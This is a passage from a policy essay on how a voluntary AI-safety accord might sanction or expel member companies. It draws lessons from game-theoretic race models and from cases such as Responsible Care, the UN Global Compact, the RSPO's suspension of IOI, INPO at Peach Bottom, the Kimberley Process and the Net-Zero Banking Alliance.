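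It is less clear how well the approach would transfer. Ostrom's farmers could often see each other cheating because the next farmer in line was waiting at the canal for water. Much of what an AI company promises to do happens inside the company, and major models come out only a few times a year. A warning may also come too late if the first breach causes a catastrophe. Ostrom's principle allows for this, since the penalty depends on how serious the offence is as well as how often it happens.

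The evidence for the principles as a whole is fairly good. Ostrom's chapter cites a review by Michael Cox of 33 studies testing the principles, of which 24 were moderately or highly supportive and only one was strongly negative. But the studies were about shared natural resources, and this count does not separate graduated sanctions from the other seven principles.

### A model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two companies can promise each other to develop AI safely. Only a company that has made the promise faces punishment for acting unsafely.

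In each round, a company chooses to act safely or unsafely. Acting safely costs money and is slower. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together, but an unsafe winner may have a disaster and lose everything. In the paper's main example, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. This produces three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, acting unsafely is better for both companies, because the extra speed outweighs the danger.
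- Between about 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were safe, but each is tempted to overtake the other.
- Above about 78%, companies choose to act safely without any agreement.

An accord is needed only in the middle zone. Punishing all unsafe conduct would help in that zone, but it would also suppress risk-taking in the first zone, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Regulators also may not know which zone they are in.

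Han and colleagues therefore let companies decide whether to commit. A company that stays out can act safely or unsafely. A company that commits can cheat, keep its word, or keep its word and punish a partner that cheats. The agreement takes effect only if both companies commit. If one refuses, a company that would have kept its word acts unsafely instead, so the company that stays out loses the benefit of its rival's restraint. The researchers simulated a population of 100 companies that tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, and calculated how common each strategy would become over time.

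When punishment slowed the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, the results were close to ideal. Companies that stayed out and took risks dominated where the danger was low, and companies that committed and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the middle zone. At higher risks, most companies acted safely without committing. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some companies committed and cheated, but the option to commit still reduced unsafe conduct in much of the middle zone.

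This is encouraging for voluntary accords with penalties, but it depends on generous assumptions. In the model, the unsafe company loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, taking a 30% risk of one would hardly be beneficial. The model also assumes that companies always find out when a partner has cheated and never accuse an innocent one. Its companies learn by copying each other over many races, whereas real developers may get only one chance at a decisive lead. The researchers expect similar results with more than two companies, but left commitments among larger groups for later work.

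In the main example, punishment reduces a cheating company's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so it falls behind even a company that acts safely. Suspension differs most from this punishment in its effect on speed. Suspending a member of an AI safety body would not slow it down like that, and might speed it up by releasing it from its promise. To have a comparable effect, the body would have to control something the company needs to build or sell its models.

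## Do industry programmes that can expel members work better?

Programmes that actually expel members may attract fewer bad performers, but the evidence is thin and comes mainly from one comparison of four American trade-association programmes. None of the main studies isolates the effect of expulsion on members' behaviour. Having the power to expel members is not enough by itself. Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme and the most studied one, had a policy of removing persistent offenders but for years removed nobody, and studies of that period found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

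Any such programme risks adverse selection, in which its label attracts the companies with the most to hide. Suppose the label is worth 10 to any chemical company, and following the programme's rules costs a clean company 2 and a dirty one 30. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, ignore the rules and collect the 10. If it expects to lose the label for ignoring them, it would have to pay 30 for something worth 10, so it stays out. A believable threat of expulsion could therefore improve a programme's membership even if the programme never expels anyone.

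### Responsible Care without sanctions

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for the accident. Every member had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have waste-reduction programmes but set no target for the amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and one of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

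King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this approach worked. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions every year. They weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then measured how far each facility was above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and part of the industry.

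Members were larger and better known than other chemical companies. They also polluted more than their size and sector would predict, and they tended to work in dirtier parts of the industry.

This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it may seem. Responsible Care was compulsory for members of an association that dates from 1872, so most of the 130 companies that took part in 1990 had probably joined before the programme existed, perhaps for the lobbying. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test because they knew that membership included the programme. They too polluted more than comparable non-members, but the relationship between membership and pollution was only about half as strong. King and Lenox found little sign that these newcomers differed from existing members, or that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

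Members also improved more slowly than non-members, by about 0.045 a year on King and Lenox's scale of relative emissions, or roughly 6% of the standard deviation (a measure of spread) between companies. But when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

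The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the members' slow progress. If members reported their emissions more fully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were and would have had fewer easy reductions left to make.

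### Allowing for the choice to join

Simply comparing members with non-members is misleading because companies choose whether to join. The programme looks worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling to reduce pollution and want help, and better than it is if the companies that join were already planning to reduce it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to solve this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure at a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then also be a member, although the pressure in New Jersey gave no direct reason to clean up the Louisiana plant. If the programme works, plants that become members this way should pollute less than similar plants outside it.

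The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for this problem and used other predictors of membership for companies with only one plant.

In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Some of the draft's analyses showed members' toxic air pollution per employee to be 7–9% higher. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, the estimated increase in members' toxicity-weighted pollution was 15.9%. The average plant in that sample was reducing its pollution by 4% a year, so such an increase would undo more than three years of progress. The difference suggests that the exact figure depends heavily on the sample and method, but neither version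 showed the reduction that the programme had promised.

Joining an environmental programme could increase pollution. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that membership can work like insurance. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can point to the programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice, so it has less to fear from cutting corners. An AI company could use its signature on a safety accord in a similar way.

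The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that Responsible Care improved safety. The programme expelled no one during that time, so some kinds of improvement do not require expulsion. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. AI companies likewise have strong incentives to prevent theft of their models, but weaker ones to stop customers from using the models to harm other people.

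### The move to outside certification

Responsible Care became stricter over time. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, the association's board decided in 1996 that members must put all the practices in place by the end of 1999. The board also began giving the names of slow members to one of its committees, which urged those companies to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure, although the association maintained that it had not expelled anyone. If they did resign for that reason, the pressure was a sanction of sorts, and it is a little too simple to classify Responsible Care as a programme without sanctions.

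From 1994, members could also invite a team of industry managers and outsiders to review their management systems. About half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a written plan for accidents during transport, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

By October 2002, the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, one of its representatives told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Independent certification became compulsory for every participant in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King and Lenox's research may have contributed to these changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,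 King writes that a federal government report credited their work with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

A certifier can establish that a company is not following the rules, but someone still has to decide how to respond. Certification probably makes expulsion easier, because an association can cite a failed audit instead of relying on the opinion of the company's competitors. The pollution studies described above all use data from before 2002, so they should not count against the later, stricter programme.

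### A comparison of four programmes

The most direct evidence on expulsion comes from *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, which Lenox and Jennifer Nash published in 2003. They studied more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries to see whether polluting companies were more likely to join each of four trade-association programmes.

According to Lenox's summary of the results, published the same year, heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection, meaning that they did not mainly attract heavier polluters, had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox infers that a programme needs a way to monitor members and a procedure for removing them. But he presents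 the link between expulsion and cleaner membership as speculation, since he and Nash did not test it separately from the other differences between the programmes.

Lenox's summary does not name the four programmes, but they are very probably the ones whose rules Nash compares, which come from the same three industries. The table shows how those programmes worked around 2000.

| Programme | Industry | Compulsory for association members? | Outside checks | Main sanction |
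|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Chemical manufacturing | Yes | Optional | Disclosure to other members |
| Responsible Distribution Process | Chemical distribution | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative | Forestry and paper | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence | Textiles | No, about a third took part | None yet | Peer pressure |

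Four programmes are very few to draw a conclusion from. The data on the 4,000 companies help to establish who joined each programme, but not why the programmes differed. If two programmes expel members and two do not, and expulsion makes no difference, the two that expel would still have the cleanest recruits one time in six by chance. Lenox describes a clear contrast between only two of the four. A third of the time, chance would make the cleaner of those two a programme that expels members and the dirtier one a programme that does not.

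Differences between the programmes other than their expulsion rules could also explain the result. Chemical distributors accepted strict checks largely because the manufacturers that supplied them wanted to know how they handled dangerous products. A distributor that lost its membership could therefore lose business, which was a much smaller risk for a chemical manufacturer. The textile programme had almost no sanctions, but its founders wanted to impress customers such as Gap and Levi's, so it might well have attracted cleaner companies anyway. Toxic emissions are a poor measure of the forestry programme, which is mainly about how companies manage woodland.

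Widespread compliance may also lead to expulsions. An association is more likely to vote to remove an offender if most of its members already follow the rules and resent the company that doesn't. Members who break the rules themselves are unlikely to vote for strict enforcement.

Even if expulsion keeps heavy polluters out of a programme, it may not reduce pollution. Suppose a programme's four members emit 50, 50, 50 and 90 tons of a chemical. Expelling the worst one lowers the members' average from 60 to 50 tons, but total emissions stay the same. The membership label becomes more accurate, which may help customers and regulators put pressure on the worst polluter. But the programme reduces emissions only if that pressure or the fear of expulsion leads a company to pollute less.

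### Auditors, customers and regulators

Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski think of voluntary environmental programmes as clubs, whose exclusive benefit is usually a better reputation. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, point to the same tension as in Nordhaus's climate clubs, where strict rules put off potential members. Suppose a club has 100 members that each cut emissions by 2 tons, and stricter rules would raise this to 5 tons but leave only 30 members. The total reduction would fall from 200 tons to 150. Expelling members involves a similar trade-off, unless the companies that leave had not been following the rules.

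Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested one such club, the international environmental standard ISO 14001. They found that certified facilities in the United States complied better with government regulations than they would have without joining. The result held after they controlled for each facility's compliance history and its decision to join. This is probably the best evidence that a voluntary programme can improve conduct, although Responsible Care promised more than obeying the law.

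Under ISO 14001, unlike Responsible Care in the 1990s, outside auditors decide who gets a certificate and can suspend or withdraw it without a vote by the facility's competitors. This is close to what King and Lenox recommend. They suspect that effective sanctions have to come from "informed outsiders", people who know what a company is doing and have nothing to gain from punishing it.

Certification does not guarantee that a company follows the standard, though. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that certified companies in China chose how thoroughly to comply, based partly on how closely customers monitored them and whether they expected those customers to punish failures. Losing an important customer could matter more to these companies than losing the certificate.

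Regulators can have a similar influence. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act that had promised to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were the least likely to follow through.

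This complicates the case for expulsion. A company that joins only because it was threatened may do the minimum, while one that joins willingly may do more if it knows regulators are paying attention. The threats in that study came from the government, so the result may not apply to threats from other members of a programme. But it suggests that a membership body would be unwise to rely on expulsion to reform the companies with the worst records.

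Later reviews are fairly pessimistic about voluntary programmes as a whole. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find the programmes quite effective, others find them useless, and a few find them harmful. They put King and Lenox's study in the last group, a harsher reading than King and Lenox's own conclusion. Coglianese and Nash observe in *Motivating without Mandates* that studies finding an effect usually find a small one, and that the most successful programmes depend on community pressure and the threat of regulation. Programmes that expel members may simply face more of this pressure.

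### Why AI is harder to study

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because American law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not its owner was a member. Nothing comparable exists for AI safety. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House commitments are perhaps the nearest substitute. The Frontier Model Forum's members scored highest, which might suggest that the Forum has avoided adverse selection, but the scores depend on what companies publish.

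There are also far fewer AI companies. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 companies and still could not be sure that members did worse. Suppose a membership body has six frontier developers, another six stay outside, and membership halves a developer's chance of a serious incident in any year from 40% to 20%. Over five years, the expected totals would be 12 incidents among the outsiders and six among the members. Even this large effect would narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance, which allows a 5% chance of seeing such a difference by luck.

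Counting incidents would create another problem, because a developer that looks hard for failures will find more of them. Members required to monitor their models closely and report failures could easily appear more dangerous than companies that never checked. Expelling the members with the most reported incidents would remove some of the most honest companies and encourage the rest to report less.

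## How have suspension and expulsion worked in practice?

Membership bodies outside AI have suspended or removed members many times, with very mixed results. The UN Global Compact has removed thousands of companies, most of which probably lost little more than the right to use a logo. A palm oil body suspended one of its founders for four months, and the company lost some of its largest customers. In the diamond trade, governments suspended one country quickly but could not agree what to do about another.

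### The UN Global Compact

The UN Global Compact, established in 2000, is a voluntary initiative whose participants promise to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Companies that join must publish a yearly report on their progress, and the Compact eventually removes those that stop reporting.

The policy dates from 2004, and CSRwire describes its three steps. The Compact's website lists a company as "non-communicating" after one missed deadline and as "inactive" after a second in a row. If the company stays inactive for a year, the Compact removes it from the list of participants. Deciding a case requires almost no judgement, because the Compact only has to check whether the report has arrived.

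The Compact first used the policy in January 2008, when it removed 394 companies. TriplePundit's *UN Global Compact Expels Thousands of Companies* (2012) reports that the total had reached 3,123 by February 2012, when just over 7,000 businesses were taking part. The expulsions have not left the Compact short of members. Sustainable Brands' *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014* reports that the Compact expelled 372 companies in the second half of 2014, while 729 joined.

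Most companies that miss a UN Global Compact reporting deadline get more time. In the first half of 2013, 3,288 participants had a report due and 2,233 companies filed one, so about 1,050 did not. The UN Global Compact (2013) announced only 99 expulsions for that period, all of companies that had failed to report for at least two years in a row.

By August 2024, the UN Global Compact's *Delisted Participants* page listed 16,095 names, including charities, associations and other non-business participants, which have their own reporting duty. *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants* (Rasche, 2016) compared two monthly bulletins and found that the number of non-business participants had fallen by 44%, from 5,332 to 2,983. The Compact apparently didn't announce these removals, so they are unlikely to have deterred other participants.

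The consequences of removal are modest. The UN Global Compact's *Delisting and Rejoining Policy* (2024) bars a removed company from using the Compact's name or logo, and the company may forfeit money it has contributed. The Compact's website lists the company as "delisted" and gives the reason. As the policy's title implies, the company can apply to rejoin.

An automatic trigger of this kind depends only on whether a company files a report, not on whether the report is true or the company follows the ten principles. A clothing company whose suppliers use forced labour could remain a participant for decades by reporting on time, while a small workshop that treats its staff well could be removed because the one person who wrote its reports had retired. The removals are therefore very weak evidence about whether the Compact has improved anyone's conduct.

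The trigger does have advantages. It rarely produces a false finding, since a company can prove that it filed a report. Nobody has to persuade a company's competitors to vote against it, and the rule is as easy to apply to a large company as to a small one. The trigger would suit some AI commitments, such as publishing a safety framework or naming an external auditor by a set date, but not a promise to keep a model's risks below a threshold.

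### The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil and IOI

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) brings together palm oil growers, campaign groups and companies that buy from the growers. Growers that meet its standards can sell their oil as certified sustainable. IOI Group, a large Malaysian producer, was one of its founding members.

On 3 April 2015 Aidenvironment, a Dutch non-profit, filed a complaint about three IOI subsidiaries in the Ketapang area of Indonesian Borneo. It alleged that they had violated RSPO standards against rainforest destruction and social conflict, as well as some Indonesian laws, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *IOI Group Suspended From RSPO for Violation of Palm Oil Sourcing Standards*. Campaigners had already brought a grievance about the same operations six years before the suspension, but the RSPO's slow complaints system had not resolved it.

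The RSPO's Complaints Panel decided in March 2016 to suspend IOI's certification. The board endorsed the decision on 25 March, and the suspension began on 1 April, almost exactly a year after the complaint. It covered the certificates of the whole IOI Group, although the complaint concerned only three subsidiaries. This greatly increased the pressure on IOI, because a problem on a few plantations now affected all the certified oil it sold. IOI remained a member but temporarily lost the benefit that mattered most commercially.

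The RSPO seems to have worked out some practical details of IOI Group's suspension at the last minute. Its panel met on 31 March to discuss how to carry out the suspension, which was due to start at midnight (RSPO, *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification*, 2016). The RSPO (2016) acknowledged in a notice to members that the panel's guidance appeared around midday on 1 April. Buyers with shipments on the way would have wanted to know much earlier which oil they could still sell as certified.

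The panel wanted IOI to repair the damage as well as stop causing it. The RSPO required a detailed chronology of the three subsidiaries' compliance with Indonesian law and a plan for restoring the peatland they had cleared. IOI also had to submit its assessments of which land deserved protection to a reviewer chosen by the RSPO. IOI could tell fairly precisely from these conditions what it had to do to get its certificates back.

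Unilever, one of IOI's big buyers and itself an RSPO member, began cancelling contracts within about a week of the suspension, according to Eco-Business' *Unilever cancels contracts with IOI*. Other major brands also dropped IOI. IOI challenged the suspension in a Swiss court but later withdrew the lawsuit, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia* (2016) reports, so the court never decided whether the RSPO had treated it fairly.

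Aidenvironment worried that the RSPO would be too easily satisfied. In an update of 7 April, Aidenvironment (2016) argued that customers should keep boycotting IOI even after the panel had approved its plans. It said it was helping an "extremely small and under-resourced" team at IOI while the company's top management made no effort to contact it. It also feared that IOI was about to clear another 20,000 hectares in the same district.

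The RSPO announced on 5 August that it would end IOI's suspension three days later. Its *Update on the Status of IOI Group's Certification* (2016) explained that the panel was satisfied with what IOI had done since March. Environmental groups called the decision premature. Eco-Business' *Green groups slam RSPO restoration of IOI's certification* notes that the decision rested on documents and work plans IOI had submitted.

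Aidenvironment did not inspect the plantations until early September, about a month after IOI got its certificates back. It then said it had no further issues with IOI over Ketapang. The Sun's *Firms agree to close Ketapang case* (2016) quotes a joint statement in which the two sides stressed that they had reached this result independently of the RSPO's decisions.

The suspension probably changed IOI's behaviour. Years of complaints and approaches had achieved little, but the company settled the case within months of losing its certificates and customers. It is harder to tell how much the RSPO achieved by itself, since Unilever might eventually have dropped IOI over the allegations alone. But Unilever acted only after the RSPO's formal finding, which gave buyers a respectable reason to leave all at once. IOI then had reason to take the finding seriously because it was losing customers.

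The reinstatement was less convincing, because restoring a peat swamp takes much longer than writing a plan to restore it, and the RSPO had less power to make IOI carry out the plan once the suspension ended. The RSPO could have returned the certificates in stages or waited a few weeks for the site visit. The equivalent for an AI safety commitment would be to require a new test of the repaired safeguard, rather than a document describing the repair, before restoring a company's membership.

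### Nuclear power's peer reviews and Peach Bottom

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the American nuclear industry's own safety organisation. Utilities created it in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island showed that one company's accident could threaten them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), named for this shared vulnerability, describes the self-regulation that followed as surprisingly successful.

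INPO sends a team of specialists, many of them from other power companies, to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team gives its findings to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO gives the plant a numerical rating. The industry's collective insurer considers that rating when it sets premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, which reports testimony by two INPO leaders after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. INPO's board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives, who therefore oversee enforcement against their own companies.

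The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a severe test of this system. Much of what happened there is public only because Austin (1988), a senior executive at the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, sent the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a confidential letter written by INPO's president, Zack Pate. In the letter, Pate described the following sequence of events.

- **December 1984.** INPO reviewers found clear signs that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives.
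- **December 1985.** They returned early and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low".
- **October 1986.** After some improvement, the plant received a 4.
- **March 1987.** The NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty.
- **September 1987.** INPO found many of the old problems again and returned the rating to 5.
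- **January 1988.** Pate wrote to the company's directors, over the heads of its management.

Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Witnesses had described operators playing video games and throwing paper balls in the control room, and one reported a time when everyone there was asleep. Pate blamed the company's leaders more than its operators. He argued that the leaders had received plenty of warning and had responded defensively.

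INPO had trouble learning the facts. General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, alerted the regulator after first trying to get the company's management to act. When INPO later asked to see the company's internal investigation, the company refused. It agreed only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know.

In the letter, Pate asked Philadelphia Electric to give copies to its insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, to the plant's other owners and to senior officials at the NRC. He did not threaten to expel the company. The insurer had made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of cover several years earlier. The company's directors, partners, insurer and regulator would now know what INPO thought of its management, and each could put pressure on it in a different way.

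Expelling the company would have ended INPO's access to the plant that most needed inspecting, without making the people living nearby any safer. Telling others about the problem kept the reviewers involved and still put the company under pressure.

The strongest pressure came from the NRC, because Philadelphia Electric could not restart the reactors without its permission. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives and told them not to expect that permission soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Zech (1988) later wrote that the company needed substantial changes in personnel and procedures at every level. The company's revised restart plan adopted two of Pate's recommendations, according to the index entry for the NRC's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station*. The company replaced its top management in 1988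 and restarted the reactors in 1989.

It is impressive that INPO's reviewers identified the plant's problems more than two years before the shutdown, but their warnings and peer pressure alone did not get the problems fixed. After the NRC closed the plant, the company took INPO's advice much more seriously because it needed to satisfy a regulator that shared many of INPO's concerns.

Peach Bottom may also make INPO look weaker than it was. INPO's leaders testified in 2010 that in its first 15 years it had persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had solved particular safety problems. Outsiders can't easily check that claim because INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. The industry's record did improve. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none by 2010, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a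 sixth of its earlier level. But government regulation and growing experience must have contributed too.

INPO also depends on companies' willingness to join. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, described INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive" than anything the NRC does, which may be why the startups are hesitant. If they can get insurance and a licence without joining, INPO has little to threaten them with.

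### The Kimberley Process and two diamond producers

The Kimberley Process, launched in 2003, is meant to stop rebel groups from paying for wars with rough diamonds. Its participants are governments, which certify their diamond exports and agree to trade diamonds only with one another. In September 2013 there were 55 participants representing 81 countries, with the European Union counted as a single participant, according to the KP Civil Society Coalition's *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013). Diamond companies and campaign groups attend as observers.

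Kimberley Process participants decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Nobody objected when the Process suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, after a rebel coalition called Séléka overthrew the government in March. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reports that the country lost the right to export diamonds to other participants and that the head of the World Diamond Council, an industry body, supported the decision.

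The case was very clear. The scheme defines conflict diamonds as those that rebels sell to fund a war against a legitimate government, and rebels had just taken over a diamond-producing country. The new rulers also had few allies abroad who might have objected.

A few years into the suspension, the participants let the country export diamonds from areas they considered peaceful and properly controlled. They lifted the rest of the suspension in late 2024. In the meantime, diamonds from areas under armed groups still reached international markets, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process*. The suspension closed the legal route for everyone, including miners who had nothing to do with the rebels, but diamonds are small and easy to smuggle.

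The Kimberley participants, by contrast, never agreed to suspend Zimbabwe. Prospectors discovered the Marange diamond fields in the east of the country in 2006, and human rights groups later documented serious abuses by the security forces there. Crisis Group notes that a Kimberley mission visited in mid-2009. The participants restricted exports from Marange.

JCK's *The Kimberley Process at War With Itself* describes how even the restrictions on exports from Marange, in Zimbabwe, broke down. Late in 2010, the participants considered an agreement that would let exports resume but included a way to stop them again, which Zimbabwe thought would be too easy to use. No one seemed to object before the deadline, and in January 2011 the outgoing chair, Boaz Hirsch, declared the agreement ratified. In February his successor, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of Congo, announced that Namibia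 had objected, although nobody could remember receiving its email. In March Yamba cited "a lack of consensus" and declared that Marange could export anyway.

The governments met in Kinshasa that June but still did not agree, according to Global Issues' *ZIMBABWE* (2011). Yamba announced anyway that exports could go ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Zimbabwe diamond export ban ends, despite objections* (2011) reports that some participants warned consumers could no longer be confident their diamonds had not contributed to violence.

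The dispute shows that a consensus rule is incomplete unless it also covers what happens when there is no consensus. Yamba treated the restrictions on Zimbabwe as having lapsed unless everyone agreed to keep them, so Zimbabwe needed only one supporter. If the restrictions had remained until everyone agreed to lift them, it would have needed its critics' approval. An AI body that requires unanimity would face the same question whenever a suspended company applied to return.

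Zimbabwe also had a reasonable argument about the wording. Its diamonds came from land that the government controlled, and a definition limited to rebels does not cover a government's abuses. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Daily Maverick, called this a major loophole and complained that members could not reach the consensus needed to close it. The Central African Republic fitted the definition and had no defenders. Comparing it with Zimbabwe, which did not clearly fit the definition and had several defenders, cannot establish which difference mattered more.

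Zimbabwe's standing recovered completely. *From laggard to leader?* (Merket and Weenink, 2023) describes Zimbabwe taking over as chair of the Kimberley Process at a meeting in November 2022.

These cases are only a rough guide to what companies could do, because their participants are states. A government can order its customs officers to turn back another country's diamonds, which is a far heavier penalty than removing a participant's name from a website. AI companies have no comparable power over a rival's sales, and an agreement among them to block those sales could be illegal.

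### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in 2021 under a United Nations finance programme. Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050 or sooner. At its peak the Alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). It closed on 3 October 2025, after most of the large American banks and several others had resigned.

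The prominent departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance were all withdrawals rather than expulsions. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks followed within about five weeks, and then Canadian banks left too. Banks were worried about lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership breached competition law.

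In April 2025 the Alliance tried to keep its remaining members by dropping the requirement that banks align their lending with the goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. HSBC and Barclays still left that summer. In August the Alliance suspended its activities and asked members to vote on replacing it with guidelines that any bank could use without joining. UNEP FI (2025), the UN programme behind the Alliance, called this the most appropriate way to go on supporting banks. The members agreed, and the Alliance ceased to exist as a membership body.

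The timing of the departures mostly supports the explanation that political and legal pressure made membership dangerous, rather than that the rules were too strict. The departures began in the United States just after the election and continued after the rules were loosened in April 2025. If strict rules had been the main problem, more of the big American banks would probably have left between 2021 and 2024, when they had to set targets, and the looser rules should have slowed the departures.

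The banks' later actions also suggest that they left because of outside pressure. Wells Fargo abandoned its climate goals after leaving, but the other five large American banks kept theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* (2025). A bank that resigned because the targets were too expensive would presumably have dropped them as well. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the Sierra Club considers the remaining targets insufficient, and undemanding targets cost little to keep.

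Lawmakers could attack the Alliance as an agreement among competitors because its members had accepted common obligations. A looser network would have given them less to object to, but it would also have achieved less. The members that left later may have done so simply because the label was worth less once the best-known members had given it up.

Threatening to expel a bank would have been useless in these circumstances. Any member could resign without penalty and keep whatever climate policy it liked, and for an American bank the legal risk of belonging probably now outweighed the benefit. AI accords face a similar risk, because a government that encourages companies to sign can be followed by one that punishes them for it.

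### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two Kimberley decisions separately because they ended so differently.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Cost to the member | Route back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Compact | Missing yearly reports | The Compact, under a fixed rule | Name, logo and possibly contributions | Apply to rejoin | Thousands removed, effect on conduct unknown |
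| RSPO and IOI | Complaint from a non-profit | Complaints panel, then board | Certified sales and major customers | Meet the panel's conditions | Reinstated after four months, complaint settled after a later site visit |
| INPO and Peach Bottom | Poor peer reviews, then sleeping operators | INPO gave the ratings, the NRC ordered the shutdown | Idle reactors and pressure from insurer and co-owners | Satisfy the NRC | New management, restart in 1989 |
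| Kimberley and the Central African Republic | Rebels took power | Governments, with no objection | Legal diamond exports | Exports from approved areas, then full return | Suspension lasted over 11 years, smuggling continued |
| Kimberley and Zimbabwe | Abuses at Marange | Governments could not agree, so the chair acted | Temporary limits on Marange exports | Chair's announcement | No suspension, Zimbabwe later became chair |
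| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | None, as banks resigned | Each bank for itself | Very little | None needed | The Alliance closed |

Organisations found it much easier to act when the trigger was clear. The Compact can remove hundreds of companies a year because there is little to argue about when a report is missing. The Kimberley participants moved quickly against the Central African Republic because a rebel takeover was exactly what their definition described, but they spent years arguing about whether the rules applied to Zimbabwe's case. However, the clearest triggers may be based on something fairly unimportant. The RSPO's standards required more judgement, and its panel took almost a year to decide, but its decision concerned what IOI had done to the land.

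The accused member must also be unable to veto the outcome, either directly or through an ally. IOI was a founding member and a major supplier, yet the RSPO's panel and board could suspend it without its consent. In the Kimberley Process, Zimbabwe needed only a sympathetic chair and a disputed email from an ally to block action against it. A frontier AI body with six members and a unanimity rule would resemble the Kimberley Process more than the RSPO, especially if some members invested in or supplied one another.

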